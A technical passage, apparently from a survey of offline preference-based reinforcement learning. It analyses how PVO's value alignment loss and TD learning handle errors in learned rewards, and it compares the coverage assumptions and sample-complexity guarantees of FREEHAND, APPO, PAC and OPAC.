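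Each additional solution is the exact solution for a different reward, its own induced reward $r_Q$. This reward gives the same differences in segment return as $\hat r$ but divides the returns differently among the steps. Training with the value alignment loss therefore in effect chooses a new division, and the policy improves only if that division is better than the one in $\hat r$.

### A task with two starts

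In a small constructed example, episodes start at $x$ or $y$, and both starts lead to state $m$, where action $a$ or $b$ ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. The data contain only the trajectories $x$–$m$–$a$ and $y$–$m$–$b$.

TD learning sets $Q(m,a)$ to $\hat r(a)$ and $Q(m,b)$ to $\hat r(b)$. The value alignment loss is zero whenever

$$Q(x)+Q(m,a)-Q(y)-Q(m,b)=\hat r(x)+\hat r(a)-\hat r(y)-\hat r(b).$$

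$V(m)$ occurs once in each trajectory and cancels, leaving one equation for four unknown values. The solution with the smallest sum of squares divides the difference equally among the four. Gradient descent starting from all zeros reaches this solution because every update changes the four values by equal amounts.

| Case | Quantity | $x$ | $a$ | $y$ | $b$ | Preferred action at $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
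| 1 | True reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | $a$ |
| 1 | Learned reward | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | $b$ |
| 2 | True and learned reward | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $b$ |
| 1 and 2 | Smallest-norm values | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | $a$ |

In each case, the recorded trajectories have returns of 2 and 1.5 under both the true and the learned reward. In case 1, the learned reward assigns $x$ the reward that $a$ earns, so TD learning wrongly prefers $b$, while the smallest-norm solution correctly prefers $a$. In case 2, the learned reward is exactly right, and TD learning correctly prefers $b$, but the smallest-norm solution wrongly prefers $a$. Either mistake lowers the return by 0.5.

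Spreading a return over its steps therefore helps when $\hat r$ divides the return among them incorrectly, but hurts if the division is already correct. The value alignment loss depends on $\hat r$ only through the number 0.5, which is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that starts from the same values in both and uses only this loss must fail in one of them.

The reward model also learns from segment totals, and a segment's total doesn't determine how the reward is divided among its steps. The model may still learn the correct division from other comparisons that contain $x$ without $a$, or by generalising correctly from similar states. Taranovic and colleagues found that a learned model predicted whole segments much better than single steps. This is a reason to distrust the division in $\hat r$, but it doesn't show that an equal division is closer to the truth.

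Spreading also reduces the gap between $a$ and $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25, which brings the policy's probabilities for the two actions closer together. Kang and Oh set $\beta$, the strength of the advantage weighting, to 10. If $a$ and $b$ are equally common in the data, the preferred action has a probability of 99.3 per cent with a gap of 0.5 and 92 per cent with a gap of 0.25. This change helps little in case 2, where the policy still loses 0.46 of the possible 0.5.

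### What selects among the solutions

The equal division depends on where training starts. If $Q(m,b)$ starts at 0.8 and the other values start at zero, gradient descent ends with 0.325 for $a$ and 0.475 for $b$. The policy then prefers $b$ in both cases, although the rewards and the loss are unchanged.

Smoothing depends on how the network shares parameters as well as on the loss. For example, suppose a value function has only two parameters, $u$ and $v$, with $Q(m,a)=u$, $Q(y)=2u$, $Q(m,b)=v$ and $Q(x)=2v$. The loss is then zero when $v-u=0.5$. Training from $u=v=0$ gives $v=0.25$ and $u=-0.25$, so the policy again prefers $b$.

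Overlapping segments leave much less freedom than the two-start data. If training segments can begin at any step of a long recording, zero loss means that every 25-step window has the same summed Bellman error. The Bellman errors must then repeat every 25 steps, by the earlier argument about reward errors. A network that doesn't receive the step number is unlikely to produce a repeating pattern that varies from step to step, so almost the only freedom left is a constant Bellman error. If PVO were trained to zero loss, it would then reproduce the step rewards in $\hat r$, including their errors, apart from that constant.

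If smoothing occurs on such data, it probably comes from training that stops early or from a network that can't fit every detail. A simple calculation supports the first possibility. Assume that each step has a separate value, $V$ is fixed and training uses plain gradient descent. Within a 25-step window, a reward pattern that rises and falls over 200 steps adds up to as much as 24 times its height, while one that alternates between plus and minus at every step adds up to only its height. The speed of fitting grows with the square of this sum, so training fits the slow pattern about 600 times faster. The TD loss would fit both at the same speed.

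When a single step has a reward of 1, the first update over all windows produces a triangle that peaks at that step and slopes down over the 24 steps on each side. Further updates gradually sharpen it.

This kind of smoothing would do little to stop errors from accumulating. Reward errors that rapidly alternate in sign already nearly cancel under ordinary backups, while errors that keep the same sign over many steps add up, and the value alignment loss fits those persistent errors first. Smoothing could still reduce the harm from one inflated action by lowering its reward and spreading it over neighboring steps. But it would also flatten a genuine reward for a single decisive action, such as opening the drawer.

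It's unclear how much of this happens in PVO. Kang and Oh train networks with three hidden layers of 256 units for 250,000 updates, and they don't report how small the loss becomes. They also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates and so changes the relative speeds. PVO and IQL both keep a slowly moving copy of $Q$, whose parameters move 0.5 per cent of the way towards the newest ones at each update, so this delay can't explain a difference between them.

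### Recordings that cross

The two-start data are unusual because the start determines the action at $m$. A Markov behaviour policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so it would sometimes take $b$ after $x$ and $a$ after $y$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that this makes cancelling errors much easier to detect.

Let $F$ be the summed reward error before $m$ and $G$ the summed reward error from $m$ onwards. Under a Markov policy, the past and the future are independent once the state is known, so

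$$\mathrm{Var}(F+G\mid m)=\mathrm{Var}(F\mid m)+\mathrm{Var}(G\mid m).$$

If the total error $F + G$ is always small, neither part can vary much. In case 1, $F$ is 1 after $x$ and 0 after $y$, while $G$ is −1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. If all four paths are equally common, their total errors are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The mean squared error is 0.5, and enough comparisons would reveal this error.

Jia and colleagues apply this reasoning at every step of an episode. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, they obtain

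$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[e(\tau)^2\big]\ \lesssim\ H^3\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\mu)\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[e(\tau)^2\big],$$

where $e(\tau)$ is the summed reward error of a trajectory, $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi$ is any other policy. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\mu$ reach the same state–action pair. Small errors in recorded totals thus imply small errors in the totals of new, stitched trajectories, provided the data cover the individual steps. The factor $H^3$ makes the limit loose, at 15,625 for 25 steps before coverage enters at all. Even so, a coefficient that compares whole trajectories can be exponentially larger than $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$.

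Crossing recordings also remove the difference between the two losses in the example. With all four paths in the data, zero value alignment loss requires all four summed Bellman errors to be equal. The errors for $a$ and $b$ must then be equal, which gives

$$Q(m,a)-Q(m,b)=\hat r(a)-\hat r(b).$$

TD learning produces the same ranking. The data that would reveal the mistake in $\hat r$ therefore also prevent the value alignment loss from smoothing it out.

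Crossing both starts with both actions doesn't determine every step reward. Adding 1 to the reward for each start and subtracting 1 from the reward for each action changes none of the four returns. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* measures how hard step rewards are to recover with a coefficient, defined as the largest possible ratio of squared step-reward differences to squared return differences between two reward functions. The coefficient would be infinite here if the reward class contains both the original and the changed rewards. But an algorithm can still choose well without recovering every step reward, because this change is potential-based shaping, which affects no decision, and the paper's guarantee for summed rewards doesn't contain the coefficient.

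Robot datasets often violate the assumption of a single Markov policy. Kang and Oh use recordings from agents whose policies changed during training, as well as mixtures of recordings from expert, random and partly random policies. In a mixture, a skilful beginning makes a skilful ending more likely, because the same policy probably produced both. Some errors that cancel each other can therefore persist, so the two losses can differ.

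### Return redistribution

Research on delayed rewards offers more evidence about dividing a total reward among steps. In these problems, the agent receives a single return at the end of an episode, and an algorithm converts it into step rewards, a process called return redistribution.

*RUDDER* (2018) introduced an influential version of reward redistribution. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as training a network to predict the final return from the episode so far, then rewarding each step by the change in the prediction. If the prediction rises from 3 to 7 when the gripper reaches the handle, that step receives a reward of 4. The redistribution is optimal if the predictor is perfect. When it isn't, *RUDDER* adds a correction so that the step rewards sum to the episode's actual return.

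Redistributing reward leaves the best policy unchanged if returns stay equivalent, a condition that *Latent Reward* (2024) credits *RUDDER* with analysing. If every possible trajectory keeps its return, every policy keeps its expected return. In case 1, the learned reward preserves the returns of the two recorded paths but not those of the other two, which is enough to change the best action.

Uniform redistribution is the closest analogue to smoothing. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes it as assuming that all steps contribute equally. In practice, each action receives a normalised average of the returns of the trajectories that contain it. On the two-start data, $a$ averages 2 and $b$ averages 1.5, so the method prefers $a$ in both cases and is wrong in case 2.

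When the four paths are equally common, the averages in case 2 become 1.5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, which ranks the actions correctly. But if 90 per cent of the $a$ recordings start at $x$ and 90 per cent of the $b$ recordings start at $y$, the averages are 1.9 and 1.6, and the ranking is wrong again. Return decomposition, which uses regression to fit a sum of step rewards to the returns, would still rank the actions correctly because it can subtract the contribution of each start. Equal spreading therefore needs more balanced data than a model of the individual steps does.

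*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* proposes a compromise between the two methods, using random sampling to avoid processing every step. When the total reward is estimated by scaling up the sum from a sample of steps, the squared loss favours equal rewards across steps. For example, rewards of 2 and 0 have the correct total of 2, but sampling one step and doubling its reward gives 4 or 0, a squared error of 4 either way. Rewards of 1 and 1 give no error. The preference for an even division is explicit in this loss, whereas in PVO it would have to come from training.

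Xu and colleagues' offline algorithm, PARTED, fits step rewards to trajectory returns by least squares. It then learns values step by step and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty in the step rewards, including uncertainty about how the return is divided among steps. It calculates the uncertainty at each step from the statistics of the whole trajectory, with the features of all other steps set to zero.

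Suppose the data in the two-start task are 100 recordings of $x$–$m$–$a$, with separate features for each step and a regularisation strength of 1. The uncertainty measure for the sum of the two rewards then falls from 2 to 0.01. For the reward of $a$ alone, it falls only from 1 to 0.50, and further copies of the same recording don't lower it below that, because they only determine the sum. The penalty would not favour either $a$ or $b$, which are equally uncertain, but it would favour a third action with a similar estimate and a well-determined reward.

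Moving reward between steps can be safe even when the amounts are large. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage of any policy as the step reward preserves the best policy, while using its $Q$ values may not. For example, suppose one route earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, and another earns 0.9 at its third and last step. With $Q$ values as rewards, the first route totals 1 and the second totals $0.9+0.9+0.9=2.7$, because each step counts the later reward again. Advantages subtract the value of the current state, which removes the repeated counting.

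Correct step information can also be valuable, as in case 2. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on a label for every step of a maths solution with models trained on one label per solution. Each model then picked the best of 500 solutions. Step labels gave significantly better results at every amount of data, whether the single label came from checking the final answer or from a larger reward model. This experiment supplied the step labels, whereas $\hat r$ has to infer how each total divides among the steps. Jia and colleagues argue that any such gap probably reflects the algorithms, because in their theory labels on whole outcomes have at most a polynomial disadvantage in the horizon.

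### Errors in the totals

Neither loss corrects a segment total that is wrong. Suppose the true rewards are those of case 1 and the learned reward is correct except for $a$, which gets 0.2 instead of 1. The trajectories then have learned returns of 1.2 and 1.5, which puts them in the wrong order. TD learning gives $a$ a value of 0.2 and $b$ a value of 0.5. The smallest-norm solution gives them −0.075 and 0.075, so both give the worse action the higher value.

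The second pair of values is closer together, but the decision is no more reliable, because spreading shrinks genuine and false differences by the same factor. The main protection against wrong totals is a better reward model, or comparisons with other segments that move the shared values in the right direction.

### Constant offsets

If $\hat r$ is too high by the same amount at every step, the error cancels between segments of equal length in the value alignment loss, but TD learning adds it up across steps. When the learned rewards average 0.5 and $\gamma=0.99$, the TD values must rise to an average of about 50, even if the differences between actions are much smaller.

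By contrast, when $V$ is held fixed and segments have equal length, the value alignment loss has exactly zero gradient with respect to the $Q$ network's final bias term, a constant added to every output. Training on this loss therefore leaves the bias term at its initial value.

The level matters when episodes can end early, as in the earlier example where an added constant made wandering better than reaching the goal. The correct values and the values for the altered reward both have zero value alignment loss on segments of equal length, so the loss can't determine whether the agent should finish the task. With TD learning, the answer depends on the arbitrary level of $\hat r$.

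Cancelling the offset could explain some of PVO's advantage without any smoothing, because PVO's network doesn't have to learn a large common level along with small differences between actions. On tasks with fixed-length episodes, researchers could test this by subtracting the average learned reward before TD training. To test smoothing, they could add errors to the true reward that leave segment totals nearly unchanged and, in a separate run, errors of the same size that change the totals. If Kang and Oh's hypothesis is right, PVO should have a clear advantage over IQL with the first kind of error and a much smaller one with the second.

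## What the theorems guarantee

Kang and Oh prove that PVO finds a nearly optimal policy if it has enough labelled pairs and enough recorded trajectories. The proof doesn't use their hypothesis that the value alignment loss smooths reward errors, so it holds whether or not smoothing occurs. Several other algorithms have similar guarantees, including one that trains its values with a step-level Bellman loss. Each theorem multiplies an error on the recorded data by a coefficient that measures coverage, so the guarantee is weak when the coefficient is large.

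### Four measures of coverage

A concentrability coefficient limits how much larger an error can be under a new policy than in the data. The simplest kind is a ratio of probabilities. State–action concentrability, which appeared in Jia and colleagues' inequality, is the largest such ratio for any step, state and action:

$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Trajectory concentrability, $C_{\mathrm{tr}}(\pi)$, is the same ratio for whole trajectories.

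The trajectory coefficient can be far larger than the state–action coefficient. Suppose a task has 25 steps with one state each, the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random, and the new policy always takes the same one. The state–action coefficient is 2, but the trajectory coefficient is $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any horizon $H$ and any $C\ge1$, some task has a state–action coefficient of $C$ and a trajectory coefficient of $C^H$.

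Ratios of probabilities ignore which errors a model can actually make. A finer coefficient compares the errors themselves. Let

$$\|r-r'\|_\mu=\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big[\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)-r'(\tau^0)+r'(\tau^1)\big)^2\Big]}$$

be the typical disagreement between two reward functions about the return difference of a recorded pair. For data from a single behaviour policy, the single-policy coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is

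$$C_r(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\,\tau^1\sim\mu}\big[r^*(\tau^0)-r^*(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0)+r(\tau^1)\big]}{\|r-r^*\|_\mu}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the average amount by which $r$ undervalues $\pi$ relative to the recorded behaviour. The coefficient is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}(\pi)}$, and it is much smaller if the reward class $\mathcal R$ contains few functions that fit the data but are inaccurate elsewhere.

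Kang and Oh use a uniform coefficient, which replaces $r$ with the induced reward $r_f$ of a value function $f$:

$$C_\mu(\mathcal F)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathcal F}}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big|\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\,\tau^1\sim\mu}\big[r_f(\tau^0)-r_f(\tau^1)-r^*(\tau^0)+r^*(\tau^1)\big]\big|}{\|r_f-r^*\|_\mu}.$$

$\mathcal F$ is the class of value functions, and $\Pi_{\mathcal F}$ contains every policy that always takes the highest-valued action under some function in $\mathcal F$. The data must therefore cover bad policies as well as the best one. If no recording shows the arm pushing the drawer sideways, the uniform coefficient may be infinite even when the single-policy coefficient for a policy that pulls it is small.

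The ratio is also infinite in the earlier drawer example, where a false reward gave the correct returns for both recorded paths but overestimated the return of an unrecorded path by 1. If $\mathcal F$ contains the optimal values for that reward, the numerator is 1 for the policy that follows the unrecorded path, and the denominator is 0.

### The guarantee for PVO

Kang and Oh assume that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, that the class $\mathcal P$ of transition models contains the true transitions, and that $\mathcal F$ contains the true value function of every policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, PVO then loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, using $M$ labelled pairs and $N$ unlabelled pairs of trajectories, where

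$$M=O\!\left(\frac{C_\mu(\mathcal F)^2\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad N=O\!\left(\frac{C_\mu(\mathcal F)^2V_{\max}^2H^2\big[\log(|\mathcal P|H/\delta)+\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)\big]}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value that a function in $\mathcal F$ can take, and $\kappa$ is the same constant as in the bound for the reward model. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both numbers.

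The proof starts from the fact that PVO's policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the induced reward of the learned values $\hat f$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true return of a policy and $J_r(\pi)$ for its expected return under another reward $r$. Since $J_{r_{\hat f}}(\pi^*)\le J_{r_{\hat f}}(\hat\pi)$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big[J(\pi^*)-J_{r_{\hat f}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{r_{\hat f}}(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

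Each bracket is the error of the induced reward on one policy. Subtracting the error on $\mu$ from both brackets leaves the total unchanged, because the brackets have opposite signs, and it turns each bracket into an error on return differences. By the definition of the uniform coefficient, each is then at most $C_\mu(\mathcal F)\,\|r_{\hat f}-r^*\|_\mu$, which gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\,C_\mu(\mathcal F)\,\|r_{\hat f}-r^*\|_\mu.$$

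It remains to show that the induced reward is close to the true one on recorded pairs. The true optimal value function is in $\mathcal F$, and its induced reward is exactly $r^*$. Because $\hat f$ minimises the value alignment loss, its loss is no higher than that of the true values, whose loss comes only from the error in $\hat r$ and in the transition model. Allowing for limited data, Kang and Oh obtain

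$$\|r_{\hat f}-r^*\|_\mu^2\ \le\ 26\,\|\hat r-r^*\|_\mu^2+\text{(a term that shrinks as }1/N).$$

The standard maximum likelihood bound then limits $\|\hat r-r^*\|_\mu$. This step requires the true reward to be in $\mathcal R$, so the theorem doesn't cover strict misspecification.

The theorem also requires far more data than the experiments used. With $C_\mu=2$, $R_{\max}=5$, a million candidate reward functions, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formula for $M$ gives about 6 million labelled pairs, ignoring the constant factor. Kang and Oh trained on 500 or 1,000 pairs, and they ran a modified version of the theorem's algorithm. The theorem shows that the idea is sound in principle, but it can't explain PVO's results.

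### Pessimism and coverage of one policy

PVO needs uniform coverage because of the bracket that contains $\hat\pi$. If the learned value is too high for a policy that the data barely cover, PVO may choose that policy. A pessimistic algorithm avoids this by giving each policy the lowest value consistent with the data.

FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, does this with a confidence set $\mathcal R(\mathcal D)$, which contains every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. When the transitions are known, it chooses

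$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)\big].$$

Subtracting $J_r(\mu)$ is necessary because comparisons constrain only differences in return. With high probability the set contains $r^*$, in which case the minimum over the set does not overstate how much a policy improves on $\mu$. The chosen policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest minimum, so it improves on $\mu$ by at least the minimum for $\pi^*$. That minimum understates the improvement of $\pi^*$ by at most $C_r(\pi^*)$ times the reward error on recorded pairs, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the data cover $\hat\pi$.

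FREEHAND needs on the order of $C_r(\pi^*)^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ labelled pairs, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the reward class. If it has to learn the transitions too, the bound gains a term that depends on how well the data cover them. With known transitions, the policy it returns is, with high probability, at least as good as $\mu$, however poorly the data cover the best policy. PVO has no such guarantee. FREEHAND's drawback is the hard search mentioned earlier, so Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that turns the confidence set into a penalty.

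APPO and PAC combine pessimism with updates that can be implemented with neural networks, and they also need only single-policy coverage. However, they need more unlabelled data, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ trajectories instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires 16 times as many. In PAC's proof, the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from the number of policies the algorithm could produce. PAC runs $T$ rounds, with $T$ of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, and each policy depends on the value functions from all earlier rounds, so there are up to $|\mathcal F|^T$ possible policies. The proof must bound the sampling error for all of them at once, which multiplies the original $1/\varepsilon^2$ by the logarithm of their number, $T\log|\mathcal F|$.

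### A step-level loss with a guarantee

The actor–critic method in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, called Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic (OPAC), keeps a Bellman loss at every step. In round $k$, it chooses a value function $f$ and a reward function $r$ together by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\pi_k,f)+\beta\,\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}(\pi_k,r,f)+\beta\,\mathcal L^{\mathrm{label}}(r).$$

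- $\mathcal L$ measures how much better the current policy's actions look than the recorded ones. Minimising it makes the values pessimistic.
- $\mathcal L^{\mathrm{BE}}$ is the TD loss summed over all steps, minus the lowest loss that any function in $\mathcal F$ achieves against the same targets. The subtraction corrects the double-sampling problem.
- $\mathcal L^{\mathrm{label}}$ is the usual likelihood loss when the labels are preferences. When each trajectory has a single numerical label for its return, it is the squared gap between the label and the predicted return.

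OPAC then raises the probability of actions with high values, as APPO does. After $K$ rounds, it picks one of the $K$ policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

For numerical labels and rewards between 0 and 1, OPAC's loss of return is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

with $n$ trajectories, if $K$ is large and the function classes are adequate. Losing at most $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $H^4C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. With 25 steps, a coefficient of 4 and an allowed loss of 2.5, a tenth of the largest possible return, this is 250,000 before constants and logarithms. The lower bound described earlier has the same dependence on $H$ and $n$, but it holds $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ at 2 or less, so it doesn't show that the dependence on coverage is the best possible.

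The bound for preferences has the same leading term, multiplied by constants that describe the comparison model. The paper treats these constants as fixed. Like $\kappa$, they depend on the range of possible returns, so they can introduce a further strong dependence on $H$ that the leading term doesn't show. The paper proves no lower bound for preferences.

OPAC can use a step-level loss because the reward error separates from the rest of the Bellman error. At each step,

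$$\underbrace{f-r^*-\mathbb E[f']}_{\text{Bellman error under the true reward}}=\underbrace{f-r-\mathbb E[f']}_{\text{part that training reduces}}+\underbrace{r-r^*}_{\text{reward error}},$$

where $f'$ is the value of the policy's action in the next state. The policy's shortfall depends on expected sums of the left side along trajectories. Training makes the middle part small at every step, and the reward error then matters only through its total. OPAC never needs accurate rewards at individual steps.

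| Algorithm | Policies the data must cover | Coverage measured on | Trajectories needed, by $\varepsilon$ | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | The best one | Trajectories | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Search over policies and reward models, hard in general |
| APPO | The best one | Trajectories | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | Alternating gradient training |
| PAC | The best one | Trajectories | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | Alternating gradient training |
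| PVO | Every greedy policy | Trajectories | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | One unconstrained minimisation |
| OPAC | The best one | States and actions | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | A min–max problem in each round |

OPAC's faster rate is partly due to how its policies are counted. Its bound leaves out logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of policies. If OPAC's policies were counted the way Kang and Oh count PAC's, that logarithm would grow with the number of rounds, and the requirement with the best choice of $K$ would again be of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate therefore assumes that the policies come from a class whose size is fixed in advance.

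OPAC also assumes Bellman completeness, a stronger condition on the value functions. For every policy, every candidate reward and every $f\in\mathcal F$, applying one Bellman backup to $f$ must give a function that is also in $\mathcal F$, at least approximately. Enlarging $\mathcal F$ can break completeness, because the backups of each added function must also be in the class. PVO doesn't need completeness, but it requires uniform coverage and a class of transition models that contains the true one.

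### From recorded totals to a new policy

OPAC's bound depends on an inequality that relates recorded totals to totals under another policy. For any function $g$ of the state and action, including a reward error,

$$\Big(\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\ \le\ H\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\ \mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

With 25 steps and a coefficient of 4, the factor is 100. If recorded totals have a typical error of 0.1, the average error in the new policy's totals is at most 1. A bound based on trajectory ratios could need a factor of $4^{25}$, about $10^{15}$, instead.

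Jia and colleagues introduced the first inequality of this kind, with the factor $H^3$ described earlier. Yuan and colleagues reduced the factor to $H$ in an inequality that limits the average total instead of the average squared total.

The inequality has a short proof. Treat $g$ as a reward, let $Q$ and $V$ be the values of the behaviour policy under it, and let $A=Q-V$ be the advantage. Then

$$\sum_{h=1}^H g(s_h,a_h)=Q(s_1,a_1)+\sum_{h=2}^H A(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\xi_h,$$

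where $\xi_h$ is the difference between the value of the next state and its expected value. Under $\mu$, each advantage averages zero whatever happened before, because $\mu$ chooses its action from the current state alone. Each $\xi_h$ also averages zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and the mean square of the total is at least the sum of the mean squares of $Q(s_1,a_1)$ and the advantages.

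Under $\pi$, the $\xi_h$ still have mean zero, so the expected total is the mean of $Q(s_1,a_1)$ plus the means of the advantages, $H$ terms in all. The square of a sum of $H$ numbers is at most $H$ times the sum of their squares. The square of each term's mean is at most that term's mean square under $\pi$, which is at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)$ times its mean square under $\mu$. Together, these bounds give the inequality.

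Yuan and colleagues use the inequality to derive their guarantee for TBRM on data from other policies. By this inequality, a small loss on recorded responses implies a small expected error for the best policy. But it helps little for a language model, because the state–action coefficient equals the trajectory coefficient when the last state and action together are the whole response. If the recorded policy gives each of 100 tokens in the best response a probability of one half, and the best policy always produces that response, both coefficients are $2^{100}$.

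The inequality is more useful for control tasks, and it applies to PVO as well. Shifting $g$ by a constant so that its total averages zero under $\mu$, and using the fact that the mean squared difference of two independent draws is twice the variance, gives

$$C_\mu(\mathcal F)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,H\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathcal F}}C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)}.$$

If the state–action coefficient is at most 4 for every greedy policy and there are 25 steps, PVO's coefficient is at most 7.1. PVO's coverage condition is therefore milder than one might expect from a ratio of trajectory probabilities, but it must still hold for every greedy policy.

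### Lower bounds for trajectory feedback

Zhan and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict OPAC's guarantee that its loss falls towards zero as the data grow. They show that a bounded state–action coefficient isn't enough to learn from trajectory comparisons. For any bound $C$ above 1, there is a task that meets it on which every algorithm's average loss is at least a constant multiple of $\min\{C-1,1\}$, however many comparisons are available.

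Zhan and colleagues mostly study rewards that depend on a whole trajectory, and they suggest that an assumption about the reward's structure might remove the need for trajectory coverage. OPAC makes such an assumption, that the reward is a sum of step rewards. This can't fully explain why the two results differ, because Zhan and colleagues' lower bound holds for tasks with step rewards.

The more likely explanation is how the trajectory pairs are sampled. Zhan and colleagues let the two trajectories in a pair come from any two distributions, whereas OPAC draws both from one Markov policy. The proof of the inequality needs a single Markov policy because the advantages might not otherwise average to zero given the past.

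The earlier task with two starts shows that coverage of states and actions can be enough for data from a Markov policy but useless for other data, though the construction in the paper may differ. If the task's two recorded paths are equally common, a policy that always takes $a$ or always takes $b$ has a state–action coefficient of 2. But even unlimited comparisons of those paths look the same in case 1, where $a$ is better, and in case 2, where $b$ is better, so any algorithm must lose at least 0.25 on average in one of the cases. Paths recorded from a Markov policy would cross, which would reveal the difference.

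Zhan and colleagues also prove that the loss can be of order $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$ with $N$ comparisons when trajectory concentrability is at most $C$. This is compatible with OPAC's bound. In a one-step task, for example, trajectory and state–action concentrability are equal.

OPAC's guarantee therefore doesn't cover robot datasets that mix several policies. PVO's proof doesn't require a Markov policy, but PVO's coefficient can be infinite on such data, as in the drawer example. When it is, the theorem gives no guarantee.

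All the guarantees for OPAC described so far also require the return to be a sum of step rewards. The OPAC paper considers a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the return is the product of step rewards of 0 or 1. It proves that any algorithm can then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for a task of $H$ steps, even with deterministic transitions and a state–action coefficient of at most 2. For 25 steps and a million labelled trajectories, the worst-case expected loss is still at least 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. So many trajectories are needed because almost all of them fail, and a failure gives very little information about which step caused it.

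### Without reward realizability

None of these theorems covers a reward class that excludes the true reward. Kang and Oh don't extend theirs to this case, but their proof makes it easy to do so. Let $e=\|\hat r-r^*\|_\mu$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on recorded return differences, whatever its cause. Stopping the proof just before it applies the maximum likelihood bound, and treating $\hat r$ as fixed when the unlabelled trajectories are drawn, gives

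$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\sqrt{26}\,C_\mu(\mathcal F)\,e+\text{sampling terms}.$$

The factor $2\sqrt{26}$ is about 10.2, so with $C_\mu=2$ and $e=0.1$, PVO loses at most about 2.04 plus the sampling terms. Adding unlabelled trajectories shrinks the sampling terms but not the 2.04.

The same argument works for exact planning, which means finding the optimal values for $\hat r$ and following them. The induced reward of those values is $\hat r$ itself, so if $\mathcal F$ contains them, the loss is at most $2C_\mu(\mathcal F)\,e$, which is 0.4 in the example.

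Much of the gap between 10.2 and 2 comes from how the proof handles limited data. With unlimited trajectories, the learned values fit $\hat r$ on recorded pairs at least as well as the true values do, so $\|r_{\hat f}-\hat r\|_\mu\le e$. By the triangle inequality, $\|r_{\hat f}-r^*\|_\mu\le2e$, and PVO's bound falls to $4C_\mu e$. If $\mathcal F$ also contains the optimal values for $\hat r$, PVO can reach zero loss. The induced reward then matches $\hat r$ on every recorded difference, and PVO's bound is $2C_\mu e$, the same as for exact planning.

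A similar calculation covers a value function trained with a step-level loss. Suppose its Bellman errors under $\hat r$ have a root mean square of $b$ per step on the recorded data. Their sum over a trajectory then has a root mean square of at most $Hb$, and the difference between two such sums has one of at most $\sqrt2\,Hb$. The greedy policy therefore loses at most

$$2\,C_\mu(\mathcal F)\,\big(e+\sqrt2\,H\,b\big).$$

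The reward error again affects the bound only through return differences. With 25 steps and $b=0.001$, the second term in the bracket is 0.035, which raises the bound in the example from 0.4 to 0.54.

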